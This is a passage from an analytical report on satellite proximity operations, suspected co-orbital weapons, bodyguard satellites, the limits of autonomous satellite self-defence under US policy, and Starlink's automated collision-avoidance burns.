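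The narrower claim, that Nivelir satellites are inspectors, has stronger support. Several of them spent their time near Russian objects. Cosmos 2504 made 11 maneuvers around the rocket stage that launched it, and in 2017 it passed within a kilometer of debris from a Chinese weather satellite. Cosmos 2562 flew near a Russian imaging satellite in 2022. The larger craft also carry cameras that can photograph either the Earth or another satellite. Most likely, Nivelir does inspect satellites and at least some of its craft also carry or test weapons.

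### China

In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein, then the second most senior officer in the US Space Force, said that commercial sensors had detected five objects "maneuvering in and out and around each other". He called it dogfighting. A spokesperson later said the maneuvers took place in low Earth orbit in 2024 (Albon, 2025, *China demonstrated ‘satellite dogfighting,’ Space Force general says*). They involved three Shiyan-24C experimental satellites and two Shijian-6 satellites, a type that outsiders believe collects signals intelligence.

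Guetlein described China practicing coordinated flying with its own satellites, as the US did in September 2026. The word "dogfighting" suggests fighter aircraft turning hard to get behind each other, which satellites cannot do. It also implies opponents, but all five satellites were Chinese. Tingley (2026), in *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space*, used the same word for the US exercise.

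American officials have reasons for suspicion besides the maneuvers. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, intelligence suggests that China's military sees counterspace operations as a way to deter or counter American intervention in a regional conflict. China has also tested "grappler" satellites in GEO, according to the CSIS study. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) describes Chinese proximity operations there as increasingly sophisticated. The docking and probable refueling in 2025 could serve a military purpose, but they could also be meant to make satellites last longer, which every operator wants.

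### Why the purposes are hard to separate

Friendly spacecraft maneuver in the same way. According to the Secure World Foundation, Britain and France have both carried out cooperative proximity operations with the United States. Wall (2026) reported in September 2026, in *2 private spacecraft zoom within 650 feet of each other*, that two Impulse Space craft had come within 200 meters of each other. These operations were cooperative because the parties had agreed to them, not because of the spacecraft's hardware.

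Inspection, repair, refueling, debris removal and some kinds of attack all start with a satellite matching another object's orbit, measuring their relative position with its own sensors and making small corrections. The small Nivelir inspectors, for example, use computer vision and laser rangefinders that work between 200 meters and 12 km. Those instruments would work equally well for taking photographs or aiming a weapon.

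These missions differ mostly in what the spacecraft does once it reaches the other satellite. A repair craft needs an arm or a docking mechanism, and a refueling craft also needs a way to connect to the satellite's tank. Debris removal is the most problematic of the peaceful uses because the craft must grab a dead satellite that may be tumbling and has no working docking aids. A craft that can do this has most of what it needs to grab a working satellite against its owner's wishes.

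Eavesdropping and jamming need less precision, and both can work from tens or hundreds of kilometers away. This matters for defining a safe distance, because a satellite too far away to raise worries about collision may still be well within range to interfere.

A slow approach in a matched orbit is a poor way to destroy a satellite by collision. Two satellites at the same altitude whose orbital planes differ by only 3 degrees cross at about 400 m/s, by the same formula that gives the velocity change needed to turn the plane. An attacker that only wanted a collision could arrange for the orbits to cross without matching them. Flying alongside for days is better suited to observing the target, listening to its signals, docking or waiting for an order. Loitering is therefore weak evidence of an imminent collision, but it does little to show whether the approaching satellite carries a jammer,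 a robotic arm or a projectile.

### Which signs help

Observers therefore look for behavior that one purpose would produce far more often than another.

A fast-moving released object is probably the best available sign of weapons work. Satellites that carry smaller ones usually release them at around a meter per second, so that both can be controlled afterwards. At 140 to 180 m/s, each kilogram of an object carries 10 to 16 kilojoules, a few times the energy of a rifle bullet. An inspector has no obvious reason to release anything that fast, so the 2020 release is stronger evidence of weapons work than any of Russia's close approaches. A slow release is ambiguous, since the object might be another camera. The absence of a release doesn't show that a satellite is unarmed, because it may carry a weapon it hasn't used.

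Launch timing can show which satellite an operator has chosen as a target. Russia launches the larger Nivelir craft as the target's orbit passes over the launch site, which avoids a large plane change like the one Cosmos 2612 made. Cosmos 2558 ended up within 0.04 degrees of USA 326. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so an error of 0.04 degrees corresponds to about 10 seconds of launch timing. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since three other launches also matched American satellites. But the timing doesn't reveal the craft's purpose, because photographing USA 326 and attacking it would require the same launch window.

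Distance is weaker evidence of a satellite's purpose than it seems. Cosmos 2588 stayed more than 90 km from USA 338, yet the tracking company Slingshot Aerospace suspected that it carried a projectile. The two Impulse Space craft came more than 400 times closer and caused no concern. Marco Langbroek, the satellite tracker who followed Cosmos 2612, thought that Cosmos 2558 might be a dormant weapon, put in position years before it would be used. If so, a sudden change in distance would be more informative than the distance itself, but it might leave little time to react.

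In 2016 the institute behind Nivelir ordered a radar-absorbing film for its satellites. Civilian satellites are not normally hidden from radar, and operators of repair craft have every reason to keep them visible. The film is therefore evidence against a purely civilian purpose, but it does not show whether the satellites are weapons, because spy satellites also benefit from being hard to detect.

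Prior notice best distinguishes a harmless approach from an attack when it comes with consent. An operator that has agreed to a visit knows when it will happen and can check that the visitor does what it promised. Notice without consent is weaker evidence of harmless intent, because an attacker could also send it. It still has some value, because a government that announces an inspection gives up surprise, and if its satellite then does something else, the government will find that harder to deny.

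Most of the military approaches described here came with no public explanation. Observers therefore have to rely on what they already believe about the other government, and Russian and American analysts watching the same maneuver would start from very different beliefs.

### The American weapons

US Air Force secretary Troy Meink, whose department includes the Space Force, told a conference in Maryland on 14 September 2026 that the United States now has "on-orbit space control weapons". He said they could defend American forces against hostile action. Smith (2026) noted in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* that no public official had made such a statement before.

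Demarest (2026) reported in *There are American weapons in space* that Meink declined to tell reporters what the weapons can do, how many there are or whether the US had tested them. He also did not disclose whether they are kinetic, meaning they work by physical impact, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026). Asked about them again on stage, he replied that the phrase "was very well thought out" and that he would only repeat it.

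The Space Force, in a description Dinner quoted, says the weapons can defend against "space-enabled attacks", in which an enemy uses satellites to find ships, bases or aircraft and guide missiles to them. If this is what the weapons are for, defending the force would mean disabling the enemy's satellites, whether or not those satellites had attacked anything in orbit.

Victoria Samson of Secure World Foundation speculated on X that Meink might mean space-based jammers. According to Smith, she also said that Russia and China already have them and that she assumes the US does too. Jammers create no debris and are much more effective at close range. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 36 km from a GEO satellite delivers a million times more power than an identical one on the ground, 36,000 km away. The actual difference is smaller because the satellite's antenna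 points at the Earth and is less sensitive to signals from the side. A jammer would still have good reason to approach its target, though not to come close enough to touch it.

The stated aim is deterrence, and the basic argument is sound, because a weapon cannot deter an opponent that has never heard of it. *Space Superiority and the Military Tools to Secure It* (Bingen, 2026) argues that integrating space control capabilities into military operations can strengthen deterrence. Meink told reporters that discussing details would not strengthen it. Details might help an opponent design around the weapons or discover that there are few of them.

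This partial disclosure casts suspicion on every American satellite that can maneuver. Before September, Chinese controllers could suspect that some American spacecraft were armed. Now they know that some are, but not which ones or what the weapons do. If a GSSAP satellite stops near a Chinese one and Washington does not explain why, the controllers cannot rule out that it is armed. A fuller statement, for example that the weapons are jammers in low Earth orbit, would have made approaches in GEO less alarming, though it would have given up some military advantage.

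The announcement probably changes little in practice. Wei's commentary about "killer satellites" appeared hours before Meink spoke, so at least some people in Beijing were already assuming the worst, and military planners there probably were too. The announcement may matter more for what it allows other governments to say and build. Samson worried that China and Russia would use it to portray the US as the aggressor or to justify their own offensive programs.

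Russia and China both responded within a day. Zakharova accused the US of ignoring the catastrophic consequences of armed conflict in orbit, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for space to be free of all weapons (Сарафанова, *Песков призвал полностью исключить размещение оружия в космосе*, 2026). China's foreign ministry urged the US to stop its military build-up and said China opposes any arms race in space (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space*, 2026). Neither government acknowledged weapons of its own. A Chinese military analyst, Song Zhongping, warned that other countries "may be forced to respond" (The Straits Times, *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race*, 2026).

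In the same speech, Meink promised "large numbers of highly autonomous systems". He runs the Air Force as well as the Space Force, so he may have meant mainly drones. If he also meant spacecraft, foreign observers will have to ask whether a satellite is armed and whether a person chose its latest maneuver.

### Bodyguard satellites

A bodyguard satellite is one that a military stations near a valuable satellite to watch for or counter threats. Secure World Foundation found in 2026 that more countries are interested in these satellites, which it counts among systems with co-orbital capabilities. The foundation also added Germany to its survey that year, citing, among other reasons, planned spending, a new space strategy and growing work on surveillance. It said these could together give Germany the means to attack space systems, "should it choose to do so". France and Germany have expressed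 interest in lasers that could interfere with satellites without destroying them.

A large military satellite may cost billions of dollars, and it shortens its working life each time it dodges an approaching satellite. A smaller bodyguard satellite could inspect the approaching satellite, block its view or jam it while the large one carries on working. A bodyguard that only watches could also make misunderstandings less likely, because its close-up images would show whether the other satellite has a robotic arm or has released something.

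An escort satellite that can also disable a threat is harder to tell from an attacker. Like a co-orbital weapon, it needs fuel, good sensors, the ability to approach an uncooperative satellite, and some means of disabling it. The main visible difference is which satellite it stays near, and in GEO even that can be unclear. Two satellites a tenth of a degree apart there are only 74 km from each other, so an escort for one is also close to the other.

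The difficulty gets worse when the escort moves to protect its satellite. Suppose a Russian satellite drifts toward an American one to listen to its signals, and an American escort moves to meet it. American controllers see this as defensive, but Russian controllers see a foreign satellite approaching theirs, sent by a country that has said it has weapons in orbit. If the Russian satellite has its own escort, Russian controllers now have a reason to move that escort too, and each side could sincerely describe everything it did as protection.

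谭 (2026), in *新闻分析｜从太空实飞演习看美国太空军事化战略*, an analysis for China's state news agency, calls the broader pattern a "security dilemma." One country arms itself for safety, others strengthen their counterspace capabilities in response, and the first country treats those as a new threat. The mechanism does not depend on who started it, but 谭 blames Washington, which is one-sided given that China destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2007.

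Governments could reduce the ambiguity by announcing which satellites are escorts and keeping them beside the satellites they protect. An escort that has stayed with its own side's satellite for years is less alarming than one that moves around the geostationary belt. But the reassurance would be limited, because an escort could leave using little propellant. At the drift rate calculated earlier, it could reach a foreign satellite 10 degrees away in about 16 days, using less than 4 m/s of delta-v to start and stop the drift.

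## How far can satellites defend themselves without human orders?

An escort satellite is useful only if a person or software recognizes a threat in time. Engineers have automated much of the work that leads up to recognizing one. No government has publicly described one of its satellites taking defensive action against a foreign satellite without a human order, but governments disclose so little about their military spacecraft that this is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

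### From a dot to a maneuver

A satellite that defended itself would have to detect an approaching object, estimate its orbit, predict its path, judge whether it was a threat, choose a response, carry it out and report to the ground.

A satellite can first detect another with an onboard camera, which shows it as a dot moving against the stars. Jackal, a spacecraft in the American exercise Victus Haze, found its target from 2,000 km away in June 2026, according to Сизов's *Приватні пілоти виконують орбітальні місії для Космічних сил США* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. At that range the target probably appeared as little more than a dot, because the wave nature of light limits the detail any lens can resolve. For a lens 10 cm wide, the limit is about 13 m at 2,000 km and 7 cm at 10 km. A satellite can therefore detect an object long before its camera can show whether the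 object has a robotic arm.

The next step is to work out where the object is relative to the satellite and how it is moving. Cooperating spacecraft can exchange navigation data. A spacecraft approaching an uncooperative target has only its own sensors, and Eddy, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, note that cameras measure relative position less accurately. The conventional tool for this is a Kalman filter. It predicts the next measurement from the laws of motion, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and corrects its estimate according to how reliable each one is. For two satellites coasting close together in nearly circular orbits, the laws of motion reduce to the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations:

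ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ

ÿ = −2nẋ

z̈ = −n²z

Here x is the object's height above the satellite, y is its distance ahead, z is its distance to the side, and n is the rate at which the satellite circles the Earth. Each dot over a letter means a rate of change, so ẋ is a speed and ẍ is an acceleration.

A satellite with only a camera cannot determine an object's distance from these equations alone. If every distance and speed were ten times larger, the equations would still hold and the object would appear in the same direction at every moment. An object passing slowly at 1 km therefore looks the same as one moving ten times faster at 10 km. A laser rangefinder or tracking data from the ground would provide the distance. Otherwise, the satellite can fire its thrusters and measure how the object's direction changes. This means it may have to maneuver before it knows whether it needs to avoid the object,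 and foreign observers could see that first burn too.

Small errors then grow. In LEO, an error of 1 cm/s in the object's forward speed shifts its predicted position by about 170 m per lap, because a different speed also means a different orbit. After a few laps, the software may not be able to tell a near miss from a collision.

Judging the threat is the hardest step. Software can calculate that an object will pass within 500 m, but a camera cannot measure hostility. Choosing a response could be as simple as looking it up in a table, and thrusters or a transmitter could carry it out within seconds. The satellite cannot report to the ground until its next contact, which may be more than an hour away. In principle, a foreign government could complain about a maneuver before the satellite's own controllers know about it.

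### Two decades of American experiments

The idea of a small guard satellite predates most of the technology for it. *Autonomous Nanosatellite Guardian for Evaluating Local Space (ANGELS)* (2005), an article on Military.com, traces the idea to papers from 1999 and 2000 that called for a "microsatellite space guard".

The US Air Force Research Laboratory launched XSS-11, a satellite of about 100 kg, in April 2005. *Cutting edge micro satellite achieves milestones* (Kleiman, 2005) reported that it approached the rocket stage that had carried it to orbit, at distances between 1.5 km and 500 m, and carried software that could plan such approaches on board. At first, however, engineers on the ground made the course corrections while the planner ran "in the background", with hands-off tests to follow, according to NBC News' *Air Force microsatellite passes key first tests*. NASA's DART, another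 rendezvous spacecraft, had crashed into its target that spring, which gave them good reason to be careful. Air Force Research Laboratory's *XSS-11 Micro Satellite* (2011) later credited the mission with developing ways to plan and oversee autonomous approaches, but gave no count of those the spacecraft flew by itself.

The laboratory first planned its next satellite, ANGELS, as a guard for another spacecraft. *Air Force ANGELS*, a Space.com report from 2005, describes a small satellite that would stay close to a host spacecraft and monitor the space around it. The name then stood for "Autonomous Nanosatellite Guardian for Evaluating Local Space". By the launch in July 2014, it stood for "Automated Navigation and Guidance Experiment for Local Space", which dropped the word "guardian" and replaced "autonomous" with "automated".

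ANGELS flew a few hundred kilometers above GEO. It started about 50 km from a spent rocket stage and moved to within several kilometers over several months. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automated Navigation and Guidance Experiment for Local Space (ANGELS)*, a fact sheet from the month of the launch, says that engineers would explore more automated planning but that the spacecraft would need authorization from the ground at set points before proceeding. ANGELS began as a design for a guard satellite, but in 2016 the laboratory handed it to a military squadron, which used the same ability to approach objects to imitate an attacker. Vasquez (2017), in *3rd SES bids farewell to ANGELS satellite*, quotes an officer explaining that it flew a "threat replication trajectory" so that the military could learn how to defend a satellite in GEO.

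Its successor, Mycroft, followed a similar pattern. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *EAGLE Fact Sheet* (2019) describes Mycroft drifting about 35 km from EAGLE, the larger spacecraft it launched with, and then approaching to around 1 km over several months. In all these tests, the target was either spent hardware or a friendly spacecraft.

In Victus Haze, True Anomaly and Rocket Lab take turns as chaser and chased, and the target tries to get away. The Space Force sets objectives and boundaries but no script, and neither company knows exactly what the other's spacecraft will do, according to Breaking Defense's *Space tag* (2026). A Rocket Lab executive told the outlet that earlier demonstrations, with dead satellites or cooperative companions as targets, were "very much kindergarten". The early Victus Haze missions were still fairly gentle. True Anomaly's Jackal circled and photographed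 Rocket Lab's Puma, which did not try to escape, and Rocket Lab completed its own approach in under 59 hours.

The pursuit began on 14 July 2026, when the Space Force told True Anomaly to close in on Puma and photograph it. The crew had a validated plan in under 30 minutes, and Jackal carried out a 23-minute sequence that included the approach burns. Puma then maneuvered away. Jackal sent its observations to the ground, where the team made and checked a new plan. Jackal flew that plan and photographed Puma. Payload's *True Anomaly Chases an Evading Target* adds that Jackal came within about 10 km, the near end of its assigned range of 10 to 20 km.

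Jackal was autonomous in some respects. True Anomaly's *VICTUS HAZE Mission Update* (2026) describes automated "open- and closed-loop tracking". Open-loop tracking points a spacecraft's sensors at the target's predicted position, and closed-loop tracking corrects the aim using what the sensors detect. An algorithm also estimated Puma's orbit from Jackal's measurements, though the company has not disclosed whether the algorithm ran on the spacecraft or on the ground. But when Puma fled, people decided how to respond and approved the new route. The company's chief operating officer called the operators "the brains" and compared them to a racing driver and the software to the car.

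True Anomaly advertises its Mosaic control software as turning "commander intent into autonomous action", but in the July pursuit the software mainly helped people plan faster. That is a real achievement, since catching an evading satellite used to be something done in simulations. But it shows more about how quickly human teams can work than about what satellites can do alone. The company plans more autonomy in later missions. How Puma chose its escape maneuvers is not public.

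### A planner that learns

Eddy and colleagues tested a more ambitious approach to rendezvous planning, using a "world model", a neural network trained to predict a spacecraft's sensor readings after each possible action. The network takes in recent camera images, noisy readings of relative position and speed, and the thrusts applied. Running the prediction several times gives a spread of possible outcomes, and a wide spread means that the prediction is uncertain. Before the spacecraft maneuvers, a separate planner uses the model to test many sequences of thrusts and picks the most promising.

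In the test, a simulated capsule had to dock with the International Space Station while staying out of forbidden zones. The new method succeeded in 53 percent of attempts across the station's eight ports, compared with 29 percent for reinforcement learning. At ports absent from the training data, the success rates were 40 and 17 percent. The model's uncertainty also helped it detect, with 98 percent accuracy, when the station had visiting vehicles docked that were not there in training.

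That last result is the most relevant to self-defense, because a satellite needs to notice when its surroundings are not what it expected. But the software detected only that its surroundings were unfamiliar, which doesn't show that they were hostile. The docking results are also far from good enough for a real mission. Almost half of the attempts failed, even though the station had a known shape and was not trying to escape. Real capsules routinely dock there using conventional methods. All of these tests were done in simulation.

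Hardware testing elsewhere is at an early stage too. In *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)*, Banker, Wozniak and colleagues (2026) describe a project that combines learned navigation with learned guidance. The laboratory for testing them on physical equipment is still under construction. They also review a useful safeguard, in which a conventional controller replaces any unsafe command from the learned software with the nearest command that satisfies fixed safety limits.

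### Which responses are available?

The responses below run roughly from least to most provocative. A satellite may be able to do something on command without being allowed to do it automatically, so the table lists ability and permission separately.

| Response | What the other side might notice | Status | Automatic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a sensor shutter | Usually nothing | In use against sunlight | Plausible against lasers, but undisclosed |
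| Dodge | A changed orbit | In use | Routine for avoiding collisions; undisclosed for attacks |
| Release decoys | New objects nearby | Proposed for satellites | Proposed |
| Send a bodyguard | Another satellite approaching | Key maneuvers demonstrated | Some steps demonstrated |
| Jam | A lost or noisy signal | In use from the ground; probable from orbit | Undisclosed |
| Strike | A damaged or dead satellite | Weapons tested; US weapons in orbit of undisclosed type | Proposed |

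Closing a shutter protects a satellite's camera from a laser and affects nobody else. But the satellite can't collect images while the shutter is closed, which matters a great deal if the camera is used to watch for missile launches.

Dodging is also a mild response, and it takes little propellant if the satellite starts early. A 2 cm/s burn made a day ahead moves a satellite in LEO about 5 km along its orbit. Satellites have moved in response to inspector satellites, as the American USA 245 apparently did in 2019, but no public evidence suggests that software made the decision.

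Missiles have carried decoys for decades, but suddenly releasing them from a satellite would be provocative because it would resemble a 2020 incident in which a Russian satellite fired an object at high speed. The other side would have to work out, possibly quickly, whether the objects were balloons or projectiles.

The order of the next two, an unarmed escort and jamming, is debatable. Jamming seems worse because it interferes directly with the other satellite, while an unarmed escort only approaches it. But a jammer can be switched off, and if the other satellite's operator thinks the escort might be armed, its approach could be more alarming than a short burst of jamming.

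Automatic strikes on attacking satellites exist publicly only as proposals, such as the British startup's laser-armed CubeSats. Space-based missile interceptors, a related technology, are closer to deployment. True Anomaly and Rocket Lab are both working on interceptors that would orbit the Earth and shoot down missiles for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Missiles leave only minutes to react, so these interceptors would probably need to be highly automated. Other governments will wonder whether the interceptors could also hit satellites.

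### When is there time to ask?

Clark (2026), in *Dogfighting in space won't look like the movies*, expects battles in orbit to be "cerebral and unhurried". For most of an approach, the arithmetic supports this. The time left is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed:

t = d/v

At 0.1 m/s, an object takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, to cover one kilometer. At 10 m/s it takes 100 seconds.

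To compare this with human reaction times, suppose that people need 30 minutes to agree on a plan, as the Victus Haze crew did. In GEO, where contact can be constant, 30 minutes is the whole delay. In LEO, a satellite may first have to wait up to 90 minutes for contact, making two hours in the worst case. Dividing the distance by the delay gives the closing speed above which people would be too late:

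| Distance | LEO, two-hour delay | GEO, 30-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.14 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 10 km | 1.4 m/s | 5.6 m/s |
| 100 km | 14 m/s | 56 m/s |

These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that the satellite notices the threat at once and that motion is in a straight line, which is a poor approximation over two hours in LEO. The 30 minutes may be too short, since the Victus Haze crew was expecting an order and didn't have to consult a president. It could also be too long, since controllers who had prepared a maneuver in advance might need only a few minutes to approve it.

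Cosmos 2612 would have taken about 3.5 hours to cover a kilometer at the relative speed of its closest pass, so ICEYE's controllers could probably have responded even after a long gap in contact. During the main approach it averaged about 3.6 m/s, which also left people plenty of time to respond when it was 100 km away.

A satellite already within a kilometer, however, could close the distance in about 100 seconds with a sudden burn of 10 m/s. Cosmos 2612 could have made such a burn, since its plane change alone required a far larger change in velocity. Controllers on the ground could do very little in that time unless they were already watching and had a response ready, so this is the case that calls for onboard autonomy.

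Autonomy may not help a satellite much when it has to dodge an attacker with little warning, because faster decisions don't make its thruster stronger. A one-tonne satellite with a 10-newton thruster accelerates at 0.01 m/s². Even if its software reacts instantly, the satellite moves only about 50 meters in 100 seconds, and an attacker that can steer could probably follow.

The case for letting satellites dodge ground-launched missiles without orders is mixed. The distance a satellite can dodge grows with the square of the time it has, so waiting for an order can sharply reduce it. The same satellite could move 1.8 km in 10 minutes but only 450 m in five, and a missile may reach LEO in less than 10 minutes. But a satellite looking for nearby spacecraft may not see a launch far below. It would need a warning from another satellite or from the ground, and a link that can deliver the warning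 might also deliver an order.

Distance is often a better source of time than speed of reaction. A satellite that keeps strangers 10 km away has ten times as long to respond as one that lets them come within 1 km. Approaching satellites could also leave this time deliberately. Banker and colleagues describe a docking constraint under which a spacecraft must slow down as it gets closer. In its simplest form,

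v ≤ kd

the time to contact at the current speed, d/v, can never fall below 1/k. With k set to one over two hours, a satellite 1 km away could approach at no more than 0.14 m/s. The constraint exists to prevent collisions, but near a foreign satellite it would also leave the other side's controllers time to think.

### Whose approval is required?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both kinetic and non-kinetic force by autonomous weapons and is not limited to land, sea or air, so it appears to apply to armed satellites. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".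 The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is weaker than requiring a person to approve each shot.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover much of what this section describes. CNAS (2023) gives the example of an unarmed surveillance drone. By the same reasoning, the directive would not cover a satellite that dodges or closes a shutter, or an unarmed escort that autonomously flies toward a foreign satellite. A foreign government could easily misread the escort's approach, and the directive places no limit on automating it.

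For armed systems, the usual rule is that three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three again before fielding. Some defensive uses are exempt from this review:

- An autonomous system that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is exempt, which would seem to include a satellite that automatically jams another satellite.
- A system that defends uncrewed "vehicles and/or vessels" against equipment is exempt if an operator supervises it. This might include a satellite that shoots at an attacker, if satellites count as vehicles. The Air Force's own satellite laboratory is called the Space Vehicles Directorate, so the argument is at least available.
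- A satellite that could strike with nobody supervising would normally need the full review.

An exempt system still has to meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgment. Supervision presumably requires a working link, so the exemption for supervised defense would be hardest to use when jamming has cut that link.

These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the aim is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what safeguards would apply if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise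 judgment. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the human-judgment requirement into law. That would make the requirement harder for a future administration to drop, though the meaning of "appropriate" would still be very open to dispute.

China has said less that applies to satellites. At UN talks in 2018, it proposed a narrow definition of autonomous weapons, with criteria that included being lethal and impossible to stop once started. Disabling an uncrewed satellite kills nobody directly, so a defensive satellite would probably fall outside that definition. No government appears to have published a rule on which defensive actions its satellites may take without human approval.

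### What if the link is jammed?

The best argument for autonomy is that an enemy would probably attack a satellite's link to the ground as well as the satellite itself. If a satellite can only respond to orders, jamming its receiver or hacking its ground station leaves it defenseless, which gives an enemy a reason to attack the link first. True Anomaly, which sells autonomous spacecraft, rightly argues that a spacecraft needs enough autonomy to keep track of its target "without the human component being a single point of failure".

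Satellites lose contact for many reasons other than an attack, such as a faulty antenna, a solar storm or a mistake at a ground station. Software that treated lost contact as the start of an attack would be wrong most of the time. It could also require other evidence, such as a nearby object, but a harmless object will occasionally pass by during an ordinary fault.

An opponent can also exploit automatic responses. If a satellite always dodges when something comes within 5 km, an opponent can send something that close whenever it wants the satellite to stop work and burn fuel. Varying the response would make this harder, but it would also make the satellite's behavior harder for others to interpret, including governments with no hostile plans. People have an advantage because they can ask whether the pattern makes sense. They are also better at handling surprises. Even in the July pursuit,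 Jackal ran hotter than usual at the start, and the operators had to adapt.

A reasonable compromise would be to let a satellite close its shutters or dodge on its own when it loses contact with its operators, but to require a human order before it jams or strikes. Mistakes would then mostly waste fuel and interrupt observations. This compromise works least well against a sudden attack at close range, where dodging achieves little and jamming or striking might be the only effective response. To protect against such an attack, a military would have to automate the most dangerous responses or keep other satellites from getting that close.

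## Could automatic collision avoidance be mistaken for a threat?

Avoiding collisions with debris and other satellites is the only form of self-protection that satellites are known to carry out by themselves on a large scale. Avoidance burns far outnumber every other kind of automated maneuver that a foreign government might misread. A single burn is unlikely to trigger a crisis, because it is tiny and moves the satellite away from the object it is avoiding. But outsiders often can't tell why a satellite maneuvered, and the same burn can bring it closer to another object.

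### From tracking data to a burn

At most operators, people still decide whether to move a satellite to avoid a collision. The US military tracks objects in orbit, predicts conjunctions (close passes between two objects) and sends operators a standard warning message. After filtering, about two alerts per satellite per week need a person to assess them, according to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026). The usual rule is to move an uncrewed satellite if the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. If both satellites can maneuver, their operators have to agree on which one will, and the Hoover Institution notes that they often do this by email.

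This doesn't scale well. Starlink had 7,852 satellites in steady orbits in March 2026, by the count in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), so two alerts each would mean more than 15,000 a week. SpaceX therefore automated the process. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, described how it worked in 2023:

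1. SpaceX sends its satellites' flight plans to a US Space Force squadron, which compares them with its catalog every eight hours. The search covers a deliberately large volume around each path, so the results amount to a map of everything nearby. SpaceX passes this map to the satellite.
2. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours. If it is going to drift out of its assigned slot, it plans a burn to stay there.
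3. The software checks the path against the map. If a conjunction is too risky, it changes the path and checks again until it finds a safe one.
4. Twelve hours ahead, the ordinary plan locks. After that, only the collision-avoidance software can change it.
5. The satellite sends details of its new path to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

Nobody has to approve each burn. SpaceX has since added its own tracking service, Stargaze, and a free platform on which operators can compare flight plans. Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* says results typically arrive in under a minute.

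### How uncertainty causes a burn

The probability of a collision depends on how well the operator knows the two positions, as well as on the predicted distance. Suppose two Starlink satellites should pass d = 200 m apart and would collide if their centers came within R = 29 m, a figure set by the span of their solar panels. If the error in their relative position follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of a collision is roughly the area of a circle of radius R multiplied by the probability density at distance d:

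P ≈ (R²/2σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²)

| Position uncertainty σ | Probability of collision | Above SpaceX's threshold (3 in 10 million)? | Above the usual threshold (1 in 10,000)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2 × 10⁻²² | No | No |
| 50 m | 1 in 18,000 | Yes | No |
| 100 m | 1 in 180 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 2,400 | Yes | Yes |

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* gives the first probability, and the others follow from the same formula. The formula is only approximate when the satellites are larger than the uncertainty, as in the first row, but the risk there is negligible. The predicted distance is the same in every row. The probability rises above SpaceX's threshold at an uncertainty of about 38 m and above the usual threshold at about 52 m. With very poor data it falls again, because the other object could be almost anywhere.

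A satellite may maneuver to avoid an object that was never going to hit it because its operator lacks good data about the object. A foreign analyst with better data might see no danger and wonder why the satellite moved. An operator that keeps its flight plans secret makes its neighbors' collision estimates less accurate, which tends to make them maneuver more often.

### How often it happens

SpaceX reports its avoidance burns to the US Federal Communications Commission twice a year. The latest report, SpaceX (2026), covers December 2025 to May 2026. First-generation satellites made 65,137 burns, an annual rate of 36 per satellite, and second-generation satellites made 142,015, an annual rate of 46 per satellite. SpaceX's satellites manoeuvre at a collision probability over 300 times lower than the usual threshold.

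| Period | Starlink avoidance burns |
|---|---|
| December 2021 – May 2022 | 6,873 |
| December 2024 – May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June – November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 – May 2026 | 207,152 |

The rise is a poor measure of how dangerous orbit has become, because the fleet grew and SpaceX lowered its threshold for maneuvering, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) argues that such counts mislead unless they are divided by fleet size and stated with the threshold. It also reports that more than 1,700 of the maneuvers in the first row, about a quarter, were to avoid debris from Russia's anti-satellite test of November 2021.

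The filing lists the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often. Five are Chinese and account for 7,037 avoidance burns. One of the five, Yaogan-36 04C, belongs to a series that outside analysts generally regard as military reconnaissance satellites. Starlink satellites made 1,057 burns to avoid it in six months, nearly six a day. If avoidance burns near military satellites routinely alarmed governments, one would expect to see signs of it here, but Beijing does not seem to have publicly protested any of them.

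Chinese constellations disclose much less. SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither flight plans nor contact details. SpaceX has an interest in stricter reporting by its competitors, but its complaints are not limited to those two countries. It also says that some operators publish physically implausible trajectories. No Chinese constellation appears to publish how many avoidance burns it makes or what threshold triggers them. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether a small burn by a Chinese satellite was routine collision avoidance.

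### Two disputes

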